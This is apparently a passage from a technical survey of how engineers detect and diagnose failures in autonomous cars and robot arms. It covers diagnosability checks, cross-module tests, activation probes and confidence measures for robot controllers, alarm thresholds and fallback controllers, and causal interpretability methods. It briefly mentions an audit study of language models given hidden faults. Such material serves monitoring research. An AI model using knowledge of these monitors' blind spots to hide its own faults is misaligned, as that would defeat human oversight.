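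Engineers can check whether a fault is diagnosable before they build the system, if they have a model of its states and events. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* credits a 2001 method with making this check practical for larger models. Engineers run two copies of the model side by side, one with the fault and one without, and allow only steps that keep the two logs identical. If the pair can repeat a loop forever, the fault isn't diagnosable. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states to check.

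The result holds only for the faults and events in the model. It also depends on accurate clocks. If the log doesn't show which of two events came first, two runs that differ only in that order look the same, and a fault that is diagnosable in theory may not be in practice. Engineers can often list the states of a driving system's simpler parts, such as the logic that hands control back to a driver, but nobody can list the states of a whole driving system that uses neural networks.

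### Modules that check each other

A system may contain several modules that can check one another but no independent record of the truth. Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien studied this problem in 1967 for groups of computers. In their model, a working unit always judges the units it tests correctly, while a faulty unit's verdicts may be right or wrong. To identify up to *t* faulty units among *n*, they found that

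*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

With only 2*t* units, two explanations can fit the test results equally well. Suppose the units form two groups of *t*, and every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. Either group could be working and correctly reporting that the other is faulty, and both explanations involve *t* faults. Adding one more unit removes this ambiguity, although each unit also needs at least *t* others testing it.

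If a camera and a lidar disagree about a pedestrian, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Adding a radar makes it possible to identify one faulty sensor. Identifying two faulty sensors would take five sources.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone adapted this idea to driverless cars in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022). They draw a graph of a car's perception modules, the modules' outputs and the tests that compare those outputs. A test might check whether the camera's list of obstacles agrees with the lidar's. One group of algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. Another estimates how probable each fault is, and a third uses a neural network trained to predict faults from the results. The graph can also combine tests from different moments, because the modules run at different speeds.

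Antonante and colleagues tested the algorithms on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using several realistic failures recreated in a simulator. They report that some of the algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives and gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The algorithms typically took less than five milliseconds to run, in which time a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves less than 7.5 centimetres. Because the researchers chose which failures to recreate, the experiments give little evidence about failures that nobody anticipated.

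Comparisons between modules work best when the modules fail independently, and in a car they often don't. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, and the software that fuses the two sensors' lists of objects follows the camera's and leaves her out. The camera's list and the fused list then agree, and the lidar's differs. Going by the lists alone, either the lidar's is wrong or both of the others are. If each list were wrong independently 1% of the time, the lidar would be about 100 times as likely to be at fault. But if the fused list repeats the camera's mistakes, the two explanations are equally likely.

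Reiter showed how to write such a dependence into the system description as a rule that a fault in one part causes a fault in another. An engineer has to know about the dependence to write the rule.

Modules can also all make the same error. Sparrow and colleagues warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, so many could fail at once. The same is true of detectors within one car. If three of them were trained on the same photographs and all miss the same pedestrian, their lists match, so no comparison test fails.

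### When nobody can say what correct behaviour is

The circuit is easy to diagnose partly because everyone knows what a multiplier should do. As De Kleer and Williams point out, someone troubleshooting a device presumes that the model of it is correct and treats every difference from the model as a malfunction. A scientist testing a theory instead trusts the observations and corrects the model.

Neither approach fits a trained neural network well. Nobody can write down a rule that turns pixel values into the word "pedestrian", so developers train a network instead. They could use the trained network itself as the model of correct behaviour, but the network would then pass every check as long as the computer ran it properly. Hand-written software can have the same problem. In the Uber crash, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions because its programmers had designed it to,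 so a comparison with the design would have found no broken part.

Testers can instead define correct behaviour by its result, for example that the detector should report every pedestrian present. This requires ground truth, and it can show that the detector failed but not which part of it failed. M1 and M2 each have a specification, but nobody knows what a particular unit in a network should output for a given picture. Researchers can change a unit's activation to see its effect, but they would still need a standard for the unit's correct behaviour.

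A partial model is sometimes enough to detect a mistake. If the software reports that a pedestrian moved 20 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart, it has made a mistake, because no pedestrian can move at 200 metres a second. Rules like this catch impossible outputs but not plausible errors, such as reporting a pedestrian two metres from her true position.

The comparison tests that Antonante and colleagues use are also a partial model. The tests treat each module as a black box, so they don't need the predictive model that de Kleer and Williams required. But someone still has to decide how closely two lists of obstacles must match, and what to infer about each module from a mismatch.

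Another option is a model that allows for errors. Suppose a healthy detector misses 5% of pedestrians, one with a dirty lens misses 50%, and 1% of lenses are dirty. A detector then misses three pedestrians out of ten. If the misses are independent, this result is about 11 times as likely with a dirty lens:

0.5¹⁰ / (0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 11

The probability of a dirty lens rises from 1% to about 10%. Three misses among another ten pedestrians would raise it to about 56%. A healthy detector could also have missed all six, so the misses never produce the strict contradiction that Reiter's theory needs, and investigators can only estimate how probable a dirty lens is. To do that, they need to know both error rates under conditions like those of the failure.

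Past failures can supply such rates. Reiter distinguished his theory from diagnosis by experience, which uses rules such as "in 90% of these cases, this part had failed." The neural network that Antonante and colleagues trained to predict faults is a modern version of diagnosis by experience. It doesn't need a specification of each module, but its training data provide little basis for diagnosing a failure unlike any they contain.

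### Where measurement gives way to judgement

Some questions about an autonomous system have no set standard for answering them, and setting one is partly a matter of choice. Sparrow and colleagues describe a system's effectiveness and suitability for its mission as "inherently qualitative judgments", and they say the same of the adequacy of training data and the quality of human-machine teaming. Numbers can still inform all of these judgments.

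Testers can measure the accuracy of training labels more easily than they can determine whether the training data are adequate. If they check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. To assess adequacy, they can count the pictures of each kind of cat and measure the network's error rate for each, but they will miss any kind that nobody thought to list, such as cougars. They can also train the network on half the data and then on all of it. If the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, more data of the same sort would probably help. If it barely changes, the network may need different data or a different design, or it may already be as good as the task allows.

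Developers also make judgements during training. Sparrow and colleagues describe a common way to train a system to recognise rare events, in which developers use roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples and penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. This makes the system's alarms more trustworthy but biases it against raising them. Developers can measure the effect of each penalty, but choosing one is an operational judgement, like choosing the radar's detection threshold.

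A similar question arises in human-machine teaming. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts them all and so makes 10 mistakes. Another rejects 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also 18 of the right ones, making 20 mistakes. The first operator scores better, but if the machine recommends targets, a commander may well prefer the second, who approved only 2 wrong targets instead of 10. The figures show how the operators differ, but someone still has to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

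Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that could guide the design of such teams, so they recommended early experiments with real operators or similar people. Porter and colleagues suggested starting from methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians already use to evaluate human teams. For instance, testers could compare a team's performance with and without a particular member. This would show whether the machine helps, even if nobody can say exactly how.

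Testers can check a system's fitness for a mission against a requirement such as 95% success, but the result depends on what counts as success and on the mix of conditions in the test. Success rates alone can't determine where a system should be used. For example, a drone that finds 99% of vehicles in open country and 60% in forest would meet the requirement only if at least about nine in ten of its missions were in open country.

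For rare disasters, the evidence often can't come from direct tests. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the US military fields systems containing explosives after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Engineers build an argument from all the available evidence rather than running millions of tests, and officials judge whether the argument is convincing.

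Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails less than once in a thousand trials. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing is below one in a million. About 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support the two separate figures, while supporting the one-in-a-million figure directly would take three million such trials of the whole system. But the separate trials don't establish that the safeguards fail independently. If both rely on neural networks trained on the same pictures, one unfamiliar object could make both fail, and the chance of an accident could be close to one in a thousand.

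## What do readings from inside a neural network predict?

Readings from inside a neural network can predict many failures, some of them before anything looks wrong from outside, but the predictions are usually less accurate on tasks that are new to the detector. Researchers collect readings from many runs, note which runs failed, and look for a pattern. Unlike the diagnostic methods in the previous section, this method doesn't require a specification of what each part should do.

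Most of the recent experiments use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the arm's movements. Like PilotNet, it produces no list of objects or rejected plans, so testers have to work with its activations and outputs.

### Confidence

Many networks give a probability for each possible answer, and testers can read it as the network's confidence. Some VLAs build up each movement from *m* tokens. If the network gave the chosen tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, a common measure of its uncertainty is

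*U* = −(1/*m*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

If every token had a probability of 0.9, *U* is about 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.3, it is about 1.2.

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate:

*P*(success | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every *c*

A calibrated robot succeeds on 80% of the runs for which it reports 80% confidence, as *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains. A robot that succeeds on only 60% of those runs is overconfident. Developers can correct this with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that maps reported confidence to observed success rate.

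A confidence figure can be well calibrated without helping to predict which runs will fail. A robot that succeeds on 60% of its runs and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence on runs that fail as on runs that succeed.

### Disagreement

Developers can also train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and see whether they agree. If *K* networks output actions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, with average *ā*, their disagreement is

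*D* = (1/*K*) Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *ā*‖²

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. If they propose −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10 degrees, it is 80. Networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data because training pushed them towards the same answers, which it did not do for unfamiliar inputs.

Disagreement can also be harmless. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, −10 and 10 degrees may both be good answers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some robot controllers' actions vary greatly from one moment to the next for similar reasons.

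Running several large networks at once takes a lot of computation, so VLA researchers often draw several actions at random from one network and measure their spread in the same way. Even so, *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing ten actions instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. The spread also can't reveal a mistake that the network makes in every sample.

### Distance from familiar activations

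Novelty measures compare a network's current activations with those it produced on familiar inputs, as surprise coverage does for test sets. For a single unit, testers can count standard deviations. If its activation averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 is three standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many units and allows for units that rise and fall together:

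*d* = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

Here *a* is the list of current activations, *μ* the list of their training averages and *Σ* their covariance matrix.

A new situation need not lead to a failure. A robot may never have seen a striped tablecloth and still put the bowl on the plate. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that uses stored activations from both successful and failed runs:

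score = distance to the successes − distance to the failures

If the current activations are 5 units from the nearest successes and 1 unit from the nearest failures, the score is 4, which suggests the run will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the novelty of what the robot sees with the uncertainty of its actions. This method needs no failed runs, but the paper tests it only on robots trained for a single task.

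### A probe trained on failures

Researchers can instead train a probe to turn activations directly into a failure score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*))

For two units with weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, activations of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.88. If the first activation falls to 0.5, the score falls to 0.27. Training adjusts the weights until failed runs tend to score high and successful runs low.

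Gu and colleagues built a slightly larger probe, also called SAFE, which reads a VLA's last layer just before it produces an action. One version scores each moment and adds up the scores over the run. They trained the probe on successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks from training and on tasks they had held back. In one simulator, they used ten household tasks with 50 runs each and held back three. On a real robot arm, they used 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and again held back three.

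The figures are ROC-AUCs, which measure how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The simulation figures are averages over several combinations of VLA and simulator.

| Reading | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 48.3% | 54.8% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
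| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Distance from stored runs | 81.3% | 73.9% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| SAFE probe | 81.4% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 64.2% |

Token confidence predicted failure about as well as guessing, possibly because it concerns the next small movement and not the whole task. It can be high for every movement towards the wrong bowl. The probe did best overall, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing on new tasks with the real arm. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures on the real tasks were too varied to leave a common pattern in the activations.

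The household simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer, and a detector that measured only elapsed time would appear to identify failures perfectly. The researchers therefore compared all runs of a task at the time when the shortest one ended.

To measure how early the warnings came, a person watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. The probe often raised an alarm before that moment. With one VLA, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the probe was probably responding to the task or the starting scene rather than a mistake in progress.

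### Doing better on new tasks

SAFE's training counts every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, the probe learns to treat the good grasp as a warning sign. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that only the highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also trains the scores to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it, which helps the detector locate the start of the failure.

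They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing would again give 50%. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are three VLAs.

| Setting | SAFE, familiar | SAFE, new | Hide-and-Seek, familiar | Hide-and-Seek, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 82.3% | 77.5% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulation | 87.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
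| π0.5, simulation | 78.8% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 99.2% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 78.4% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

The new method did better on every set of new tasks. Distance measures were less dependable. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance scored 67.0% on familiar tasks but only 51.3% on new ones. The new tasks came from the same collections as the familiar ones and used the same robot, so these results don't show how well a detector would work in an unfamiliar building.

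### Are outside signs just as good?

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures from a robot's commands, the task description and the elapsed time, without reading any activations. Many VLAs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. ActProbe measures how much the new plan differs from the old one where they overlap, and how large the commanded movements are. If the robot was about to move 3 centimetres left and now plans to move 2 centimetres right, something may be wrong.

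Huang and colleagues scored the detectors on only the first quarter of each run. ActProbe beat the best version of SAFE in all four settings with new tasks, by 0.7 to 10.4 percentage points of ROC-AUC, and won three of five comparisons on familiar tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe partly learns what its training tasks look like.

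Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found more of an advantage in looking inside. They trained a probe to read how much of a task remains, using only successful runs. At time *t* in a run of length *T*, the remaining share is 1 − *t*/*T*. The monitor compares the probe's reading with the average schedule:

score = remaining share read by the probe − (1 − *t* / average length)

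If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe reads 0.8 at that point, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitors in simulation on 600 runs across six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. On new tasks, the progress probe reached a ROC-AUC of 90.0% and SAFE reached 89.6%, while the best monitor of actions reached 84.3%. Two monitors of camera images scored about 88% when all tasks were included in training, but only about 66% on new tasks. They did not test ActProbe, and they scored whole runs, so their results don't contradict Huang's finding about early warnings.

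The progress probe detected few failures early in a run. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs raised a false alarm, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. One version of SAFE had detected 11%, 37% and 72% by the same points.

Another kind of outside monitor is a separate vision-language model that watches the video. In Park and colleagues' comparison, such a monitor reached 71.2% balanced accuracy and took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own detector reached 84.3% and took a thousandth of a second. The accuracy gap depends on the outside model. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained one on successful and failed robot runs, it matched their probe's accuracy but was still over 10,000 times slower. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a visual detector to forecast how risky the scene will become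 if the robot carries out its proposed action.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that engineers have to refit an activation monitor for each new robot controller. They can often reuse an outside monitor, which also doesn't require the developer's permission to look inside the controller.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes a runtime monitor once someone chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

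They collect *n* successful runs that the detector did not see in training and note the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share *α* of successful runs, they set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of these scores, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 19 runs and an *α* of 10%, *k* is 18. A twentieth successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It raises a false alarm only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. SAFE uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run.

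The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new run comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions as the earlier ones. A new task breaks this assumption. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five settings. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average rate over the mix, so a difficult task may have far more false alarms than the rest.

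Conformal prediction also doesn't limit how many failures a detector misses. Even a detector that gave random scores would meet the same limit on false alarms. Strict limits also require a lot of data. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 successful runs, testers need at least 999 successful runs to set the threshold. Park and colleagues used limits of 15% to 25%, which would be far too high for most cars.

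### Time to act, and a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if there is time to respond. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 5 m/s² needs

*v*² / 2*a* = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 3 metres first. The alarm must therefore come at least 25.5 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before the point of collision.

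In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a collision monitor on Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulated highway and city traffic. The monitor looks for patterns across several modules over time. It gave a median warning of between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds, and each check took about 2.5 milliseconds. At 15 metres a second, a warning of 2.8 seconds leaves 42 metres, enough to stop. But half the warnings gave less time than the median, and some of those may have come too late.

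In runtime assurance, the monitor can hand control to a simpler fallback controller. For example, a neural network might normally drive the car, while the fallback can only brake in its lane. Because the fallback does so little, engineers can analyse it much more thoroughly than the network. They then use what it can do to work out when the monitor must switch. In the example above, it must switch while at least 25.5 metres of clear road remain.

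A monitor of this kind can track the car's speed and distance without reading any activations. Haugh and colleagues expected that monitors of autonomous systems would also have to track the systems' decisions. Activation readings could help by prompting a switch earlier, before the car nears its physical limits. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a similar use of calibrated uncertainty to decide whether an aircraft's vision-based landing system is available.

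The fallback may keep the car safe but still make it fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that drives safely but skips a checkpoint it had to visit. The paper proposes a monitor that predicts where each command will lead and rejects any that would leave the car unable to both drive safely and finish its mission.

A fallback also needs correct information. If it relies on the same list of objects as the network and the list leaves out a pedestrian, both controllers will act as if the road is clear. Volvo's emergency braking would have been a separate safeguard in the Tempe crash, but Uber had switched it off.

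### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one decision in 1,000 fails. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95% of failures, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of good decisions. In 100,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Decision is good | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. An alarm still raises the chance of a failure about 19-fold, and the absence of one lowers it from one in 1,000 to one in 19,000. But an operator who checks each alarm will find nothing wrong 98% of the time and may start to ignore them.

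This problem can be hard to see in published results because researchers often test on equal numbers of failures and successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe caught 64% of failures by the end of the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, about 93% of its alarms are correct when half the runs fail, but only about 1.3% would be correct if one run in 1,000 failed.

Frequent checks make false alarms more of a nuisance. Cheng and colleagues compared monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to each frame and the monitor checks ten frames a second, it would raise an average of one false alarm every two seconds of safe driving, although in practice the alarms would come in clusters.

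Half the alarms in the example would be correct if the detector raised a false alarm on no more than about one good decision in 1,050. Engineers could also require two detectors to agree. If both were as accurate as the one in the example and made independent mistakes, about 27% of their joint alarms would be correct, but they would miss nearly 10% of failures instead of 5%. Two probes on the same network are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

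The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A robot arm can pause for a second with little harm, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a good monitor as one that makes a system safer without making it less available.

### Failures without a cause, and failures without a warning

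An alarm usually gives an investigator a single failure score. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, a high score doesn't show whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this detail. They train a second network to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and match some of these features to facts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". When the monitor raises an alarm, it also lists the named features that contributed most. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor reports that the gripper closed too early. With π0.5, a monitor using the named features detected failures about as well as one using the full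 activations (ROC-AUC of 99.1% against 98.8%) and raised half as many false alarms.

A feature may match a fact without affecting the robot's actions, so researchers need a separate experiment to show that the network used the feature. Even a correct report of an early closure wouldn't show whether the training data or the algorithm caused it.

Some failures may leave too little trace in the activations. On the real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their probe was worst at recognising failures when the robot poured coffee beans, with a ROC-AUC of only 26%. They suggest that beans can spill by chance during normal movements, and that a few spilled beans barely change the image. That doesn't explain why the probe scored 84% on the same task when they trained it only on other tasks. They had only 20 runs of each task, so either figure could be a fluke.

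A network can also be confidently wrong. The image classifiers that relied on brightness would probably label a sunlit Russian tank as American with high confidence. Other networks trained on the same pictures may have learned the same shortcut, so they would agree. The activations for this picture may be close to those for sunlit American tanks, so it wouldn't seem new. A probe could learn to flag the mistake if its training examples included sunlit Russian tanks marked as failures, but testers who had those examples would already have found the fault.

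## Does an internal reading show what caused the decision?

An internal reading does not by itself show what caused a decision. If a probe can tell from a car's activations that it is dark, that shows only that the information is present in the network. The car may still brake the same way by day and by night. Even if darkness usually affects its braking, it may have played no part in a particular crash. Investigators need an experiment to show that the network uses the information. They need another, on the run that ended in the crash, to show that the information caused that decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of trained networks, likewise distinguishes identifying what a model represents from explaining how it turns that information into behaviour.

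### Information that the output ignores

Suppose a network decides how hard a car should brake, and its last layer before the output has two units. The braking command, in m/s², is the activation of unit 1 minus that of unit 2.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day, pedestrian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Night, clear road | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Night, pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 3 |

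A probe that labels a picture "night" whenever unit 2's activation exceeds 1 classifies all four pictures correctly. But darkness raises both units' activations by 2, and subtracting one from the other cancels the increase, so the car brakes only when there is a pedestrian.

A probe that predicts failures can have the same weakness. If the car's camera misses more pedestrians in the dark, a probe that detects darkness will predict failures fairly well, even though the network doesn't use information about darkness to control the brakes. The probe is still useful as an alarm, but removing that information from the network would not prevent these failures.

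### Removing information

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes. A common method removes a direction from the activations:

1. Record the activations for many inputs with the property and many without it.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the property moves the activations. Darkness moves them by (2, 2), which gives the direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2.
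3. Remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction: *a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare the output with the original.

For the pedestrian at night, (5, 2) becomes (1.5, −1.5), and the car still brakes at 3 m/s². The daytime pedestrian now gives the same two numbers, so no probe could distinguish night from day. The braking is unchanged in all four pictures, which shows that the network doesn't use darkness.

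A researcher who relied on the probe might instead set unit 2 to zero, because that is the unit the probe reads. On a clear road at night, the activations would become (2, 0) and the car would brake needlessly at 2 m/s². Darkness would seem to affect the braking, but none of the four pictures produces (2, 0), so the experiment shows how the network behaves in a state it does not normally enter.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar problem in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. He selected 12 units and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting the 12 units to zero cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. But the margin barely moved when he gave the selected units the values they had taken on questions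 about other capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. The model relied on these units, so zeroing them lowered the margin even though they held no detectable information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

Removing a component can also hide a real cause if the network has a backup. Researchers have found components in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that stay mostly inactive until someone removes the components that normally perform the same function. Suppose the main pathway adds 3 to an output and the backup adds nothing. When a researcher removes the main pathway, the backup switches on and adds 2.5, so the output falls by only 0.5. The main pathway then seems to matter little, although it supplied the whole amount in the normal run. If the researcher holds the backup at its recorded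 value of zero during the test, the output falls by 3. But this test, too, creates a combination of activations that the network would not produce by itself.

### Copying activations from another run

In activation patching, researchers replace activations with real ones from a different run:

1. Run the network on one input, such as a road with a pedestrian, and store the activations.
2. Run it on a second input that differs in the property of interest, such as the same road without the pedestrian.
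3. During the second run, overwrite some of the activations with the stored ones.
4. See whether the output moves towards that of the first run.

Copying both activations from "day, pedestrian" into "night, clear road" makes the car brake at 3 m/s², so these two units carry what the network needs to brake for a pedestrian. Copying only unit 2 from "day, clear road" gives (2, 0) again, a combination that never occurs in a real picture, although each number does separately.

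Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of networks, removed 18 units from a large language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from the villain, Scar, to the hero, Simba. Yavuz used patching to study this effect in three smaller models. He gave them two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which require a model to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. He then copied in the activations of 12 selected units from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. The models switched to preferring the intermediate answer, such as Simba, on 28 of 32 questions. Copying 12 random units never had this effect.

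This suggests that the 12 units carry the intermediate answer, but part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, whatever the new activations contained. When Yavuz copied activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by about half as much as with the matching one. The study is a pilot with small models and at most 11 questions for each, so the proportion could be quite different for other models or questions.

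Patching may also produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway that stays dormant on normal inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) attributes this objection to Makelov and colleagues (2023).

### Amplifying a feature

Researchers can also add more of a feature instead of removing it, which they call steering. They take the direction *v* that separates two kinds of input, multiply it by a chosen strength *c*, and add it to the activations:

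*a*′ = *a* + *c* × *v*

If the behaviour grows stronger as *c* rises, the direction can influence the output. In the braking example, adding any multiple of (2, 2) changes nothing. Adding 3 to unit 2 alone changes "day, pedestrian" from (3, 0) to (3, 3), and the car stops braking for the pedestrian. This shows that unit 2 could stop the car from braking, but no picture in the table makes it do so.

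Strong steering can produce behaviour that the original system would not have shown. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards honesty to help an investigator discover the models' hidden faults. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

### An average effect and a single decision

Even a sound experiment of this kind usually shows only what a feature does on average over many inputs. To explain a particular failure, investigators have to intervene in a replay of the failed run. They may also have to test causes in combination, as with faults in two stages. For example, if a pedestrian and a red light would each have made the car brake, the car will still brake when only one of them is removed.

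Averaging also limits the Jacobian lens, a recent tool from the AI company Anthropic that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures each activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, since a probe needs only a correlation. It shows that certain internal states tend to influence what the model says later.

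An internal reading based on average effects does not establish why the model gave one particular answer. If a concept makes an answer 10 percentage points more likely in half of all contexts and 10 points less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the answer's likelihood every time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that only a privileged set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. In their commentary on this work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe this set as lying within a band of the model's intermediate layers. If these accounts are right, the lens might find no trace of a failure that began in the automatic processing.

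### A chip that everyone understands

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested their field's methods on a machine whose workings they already knew, the processor in an early Atari games console. They used a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 of the processor's transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of the chip.

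"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These results correctly identify which transistors each game needs to start, but they can mislead about what the transistors do. A neuroscientist might call a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", even though the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, that the games use in different ways.

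Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found a few with a strong relationship, like a unit that a probe could read. They knew from the chip's design that none of the examples they examined directly helped set the brightness. Activity and brightness were probably related because both changed between stages of a game.

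Another method tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers for the chip to work on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall* and falsely detected a connection between two independent parts of the chip during *Donkey Kong*. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors at once identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

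The methods did not reveal how the chip works as a whole, even though the recordings were complete. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, then repeats the cycle. Electrical engineering students learn this cycle from a diagram.

The test was somewhat unfair to the methods because the researchers recorded only the start of three complicated programs. They acknowledged that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A chip also differs from a brain or a trained network in many ways. But researchers studying a neural network have the same advantages as Jonas and Kording, since they can record every activation and change any part. The study shows that these advantages are not enough without experiments that isolate one function at a time.

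### Several explanations for the same behaviour

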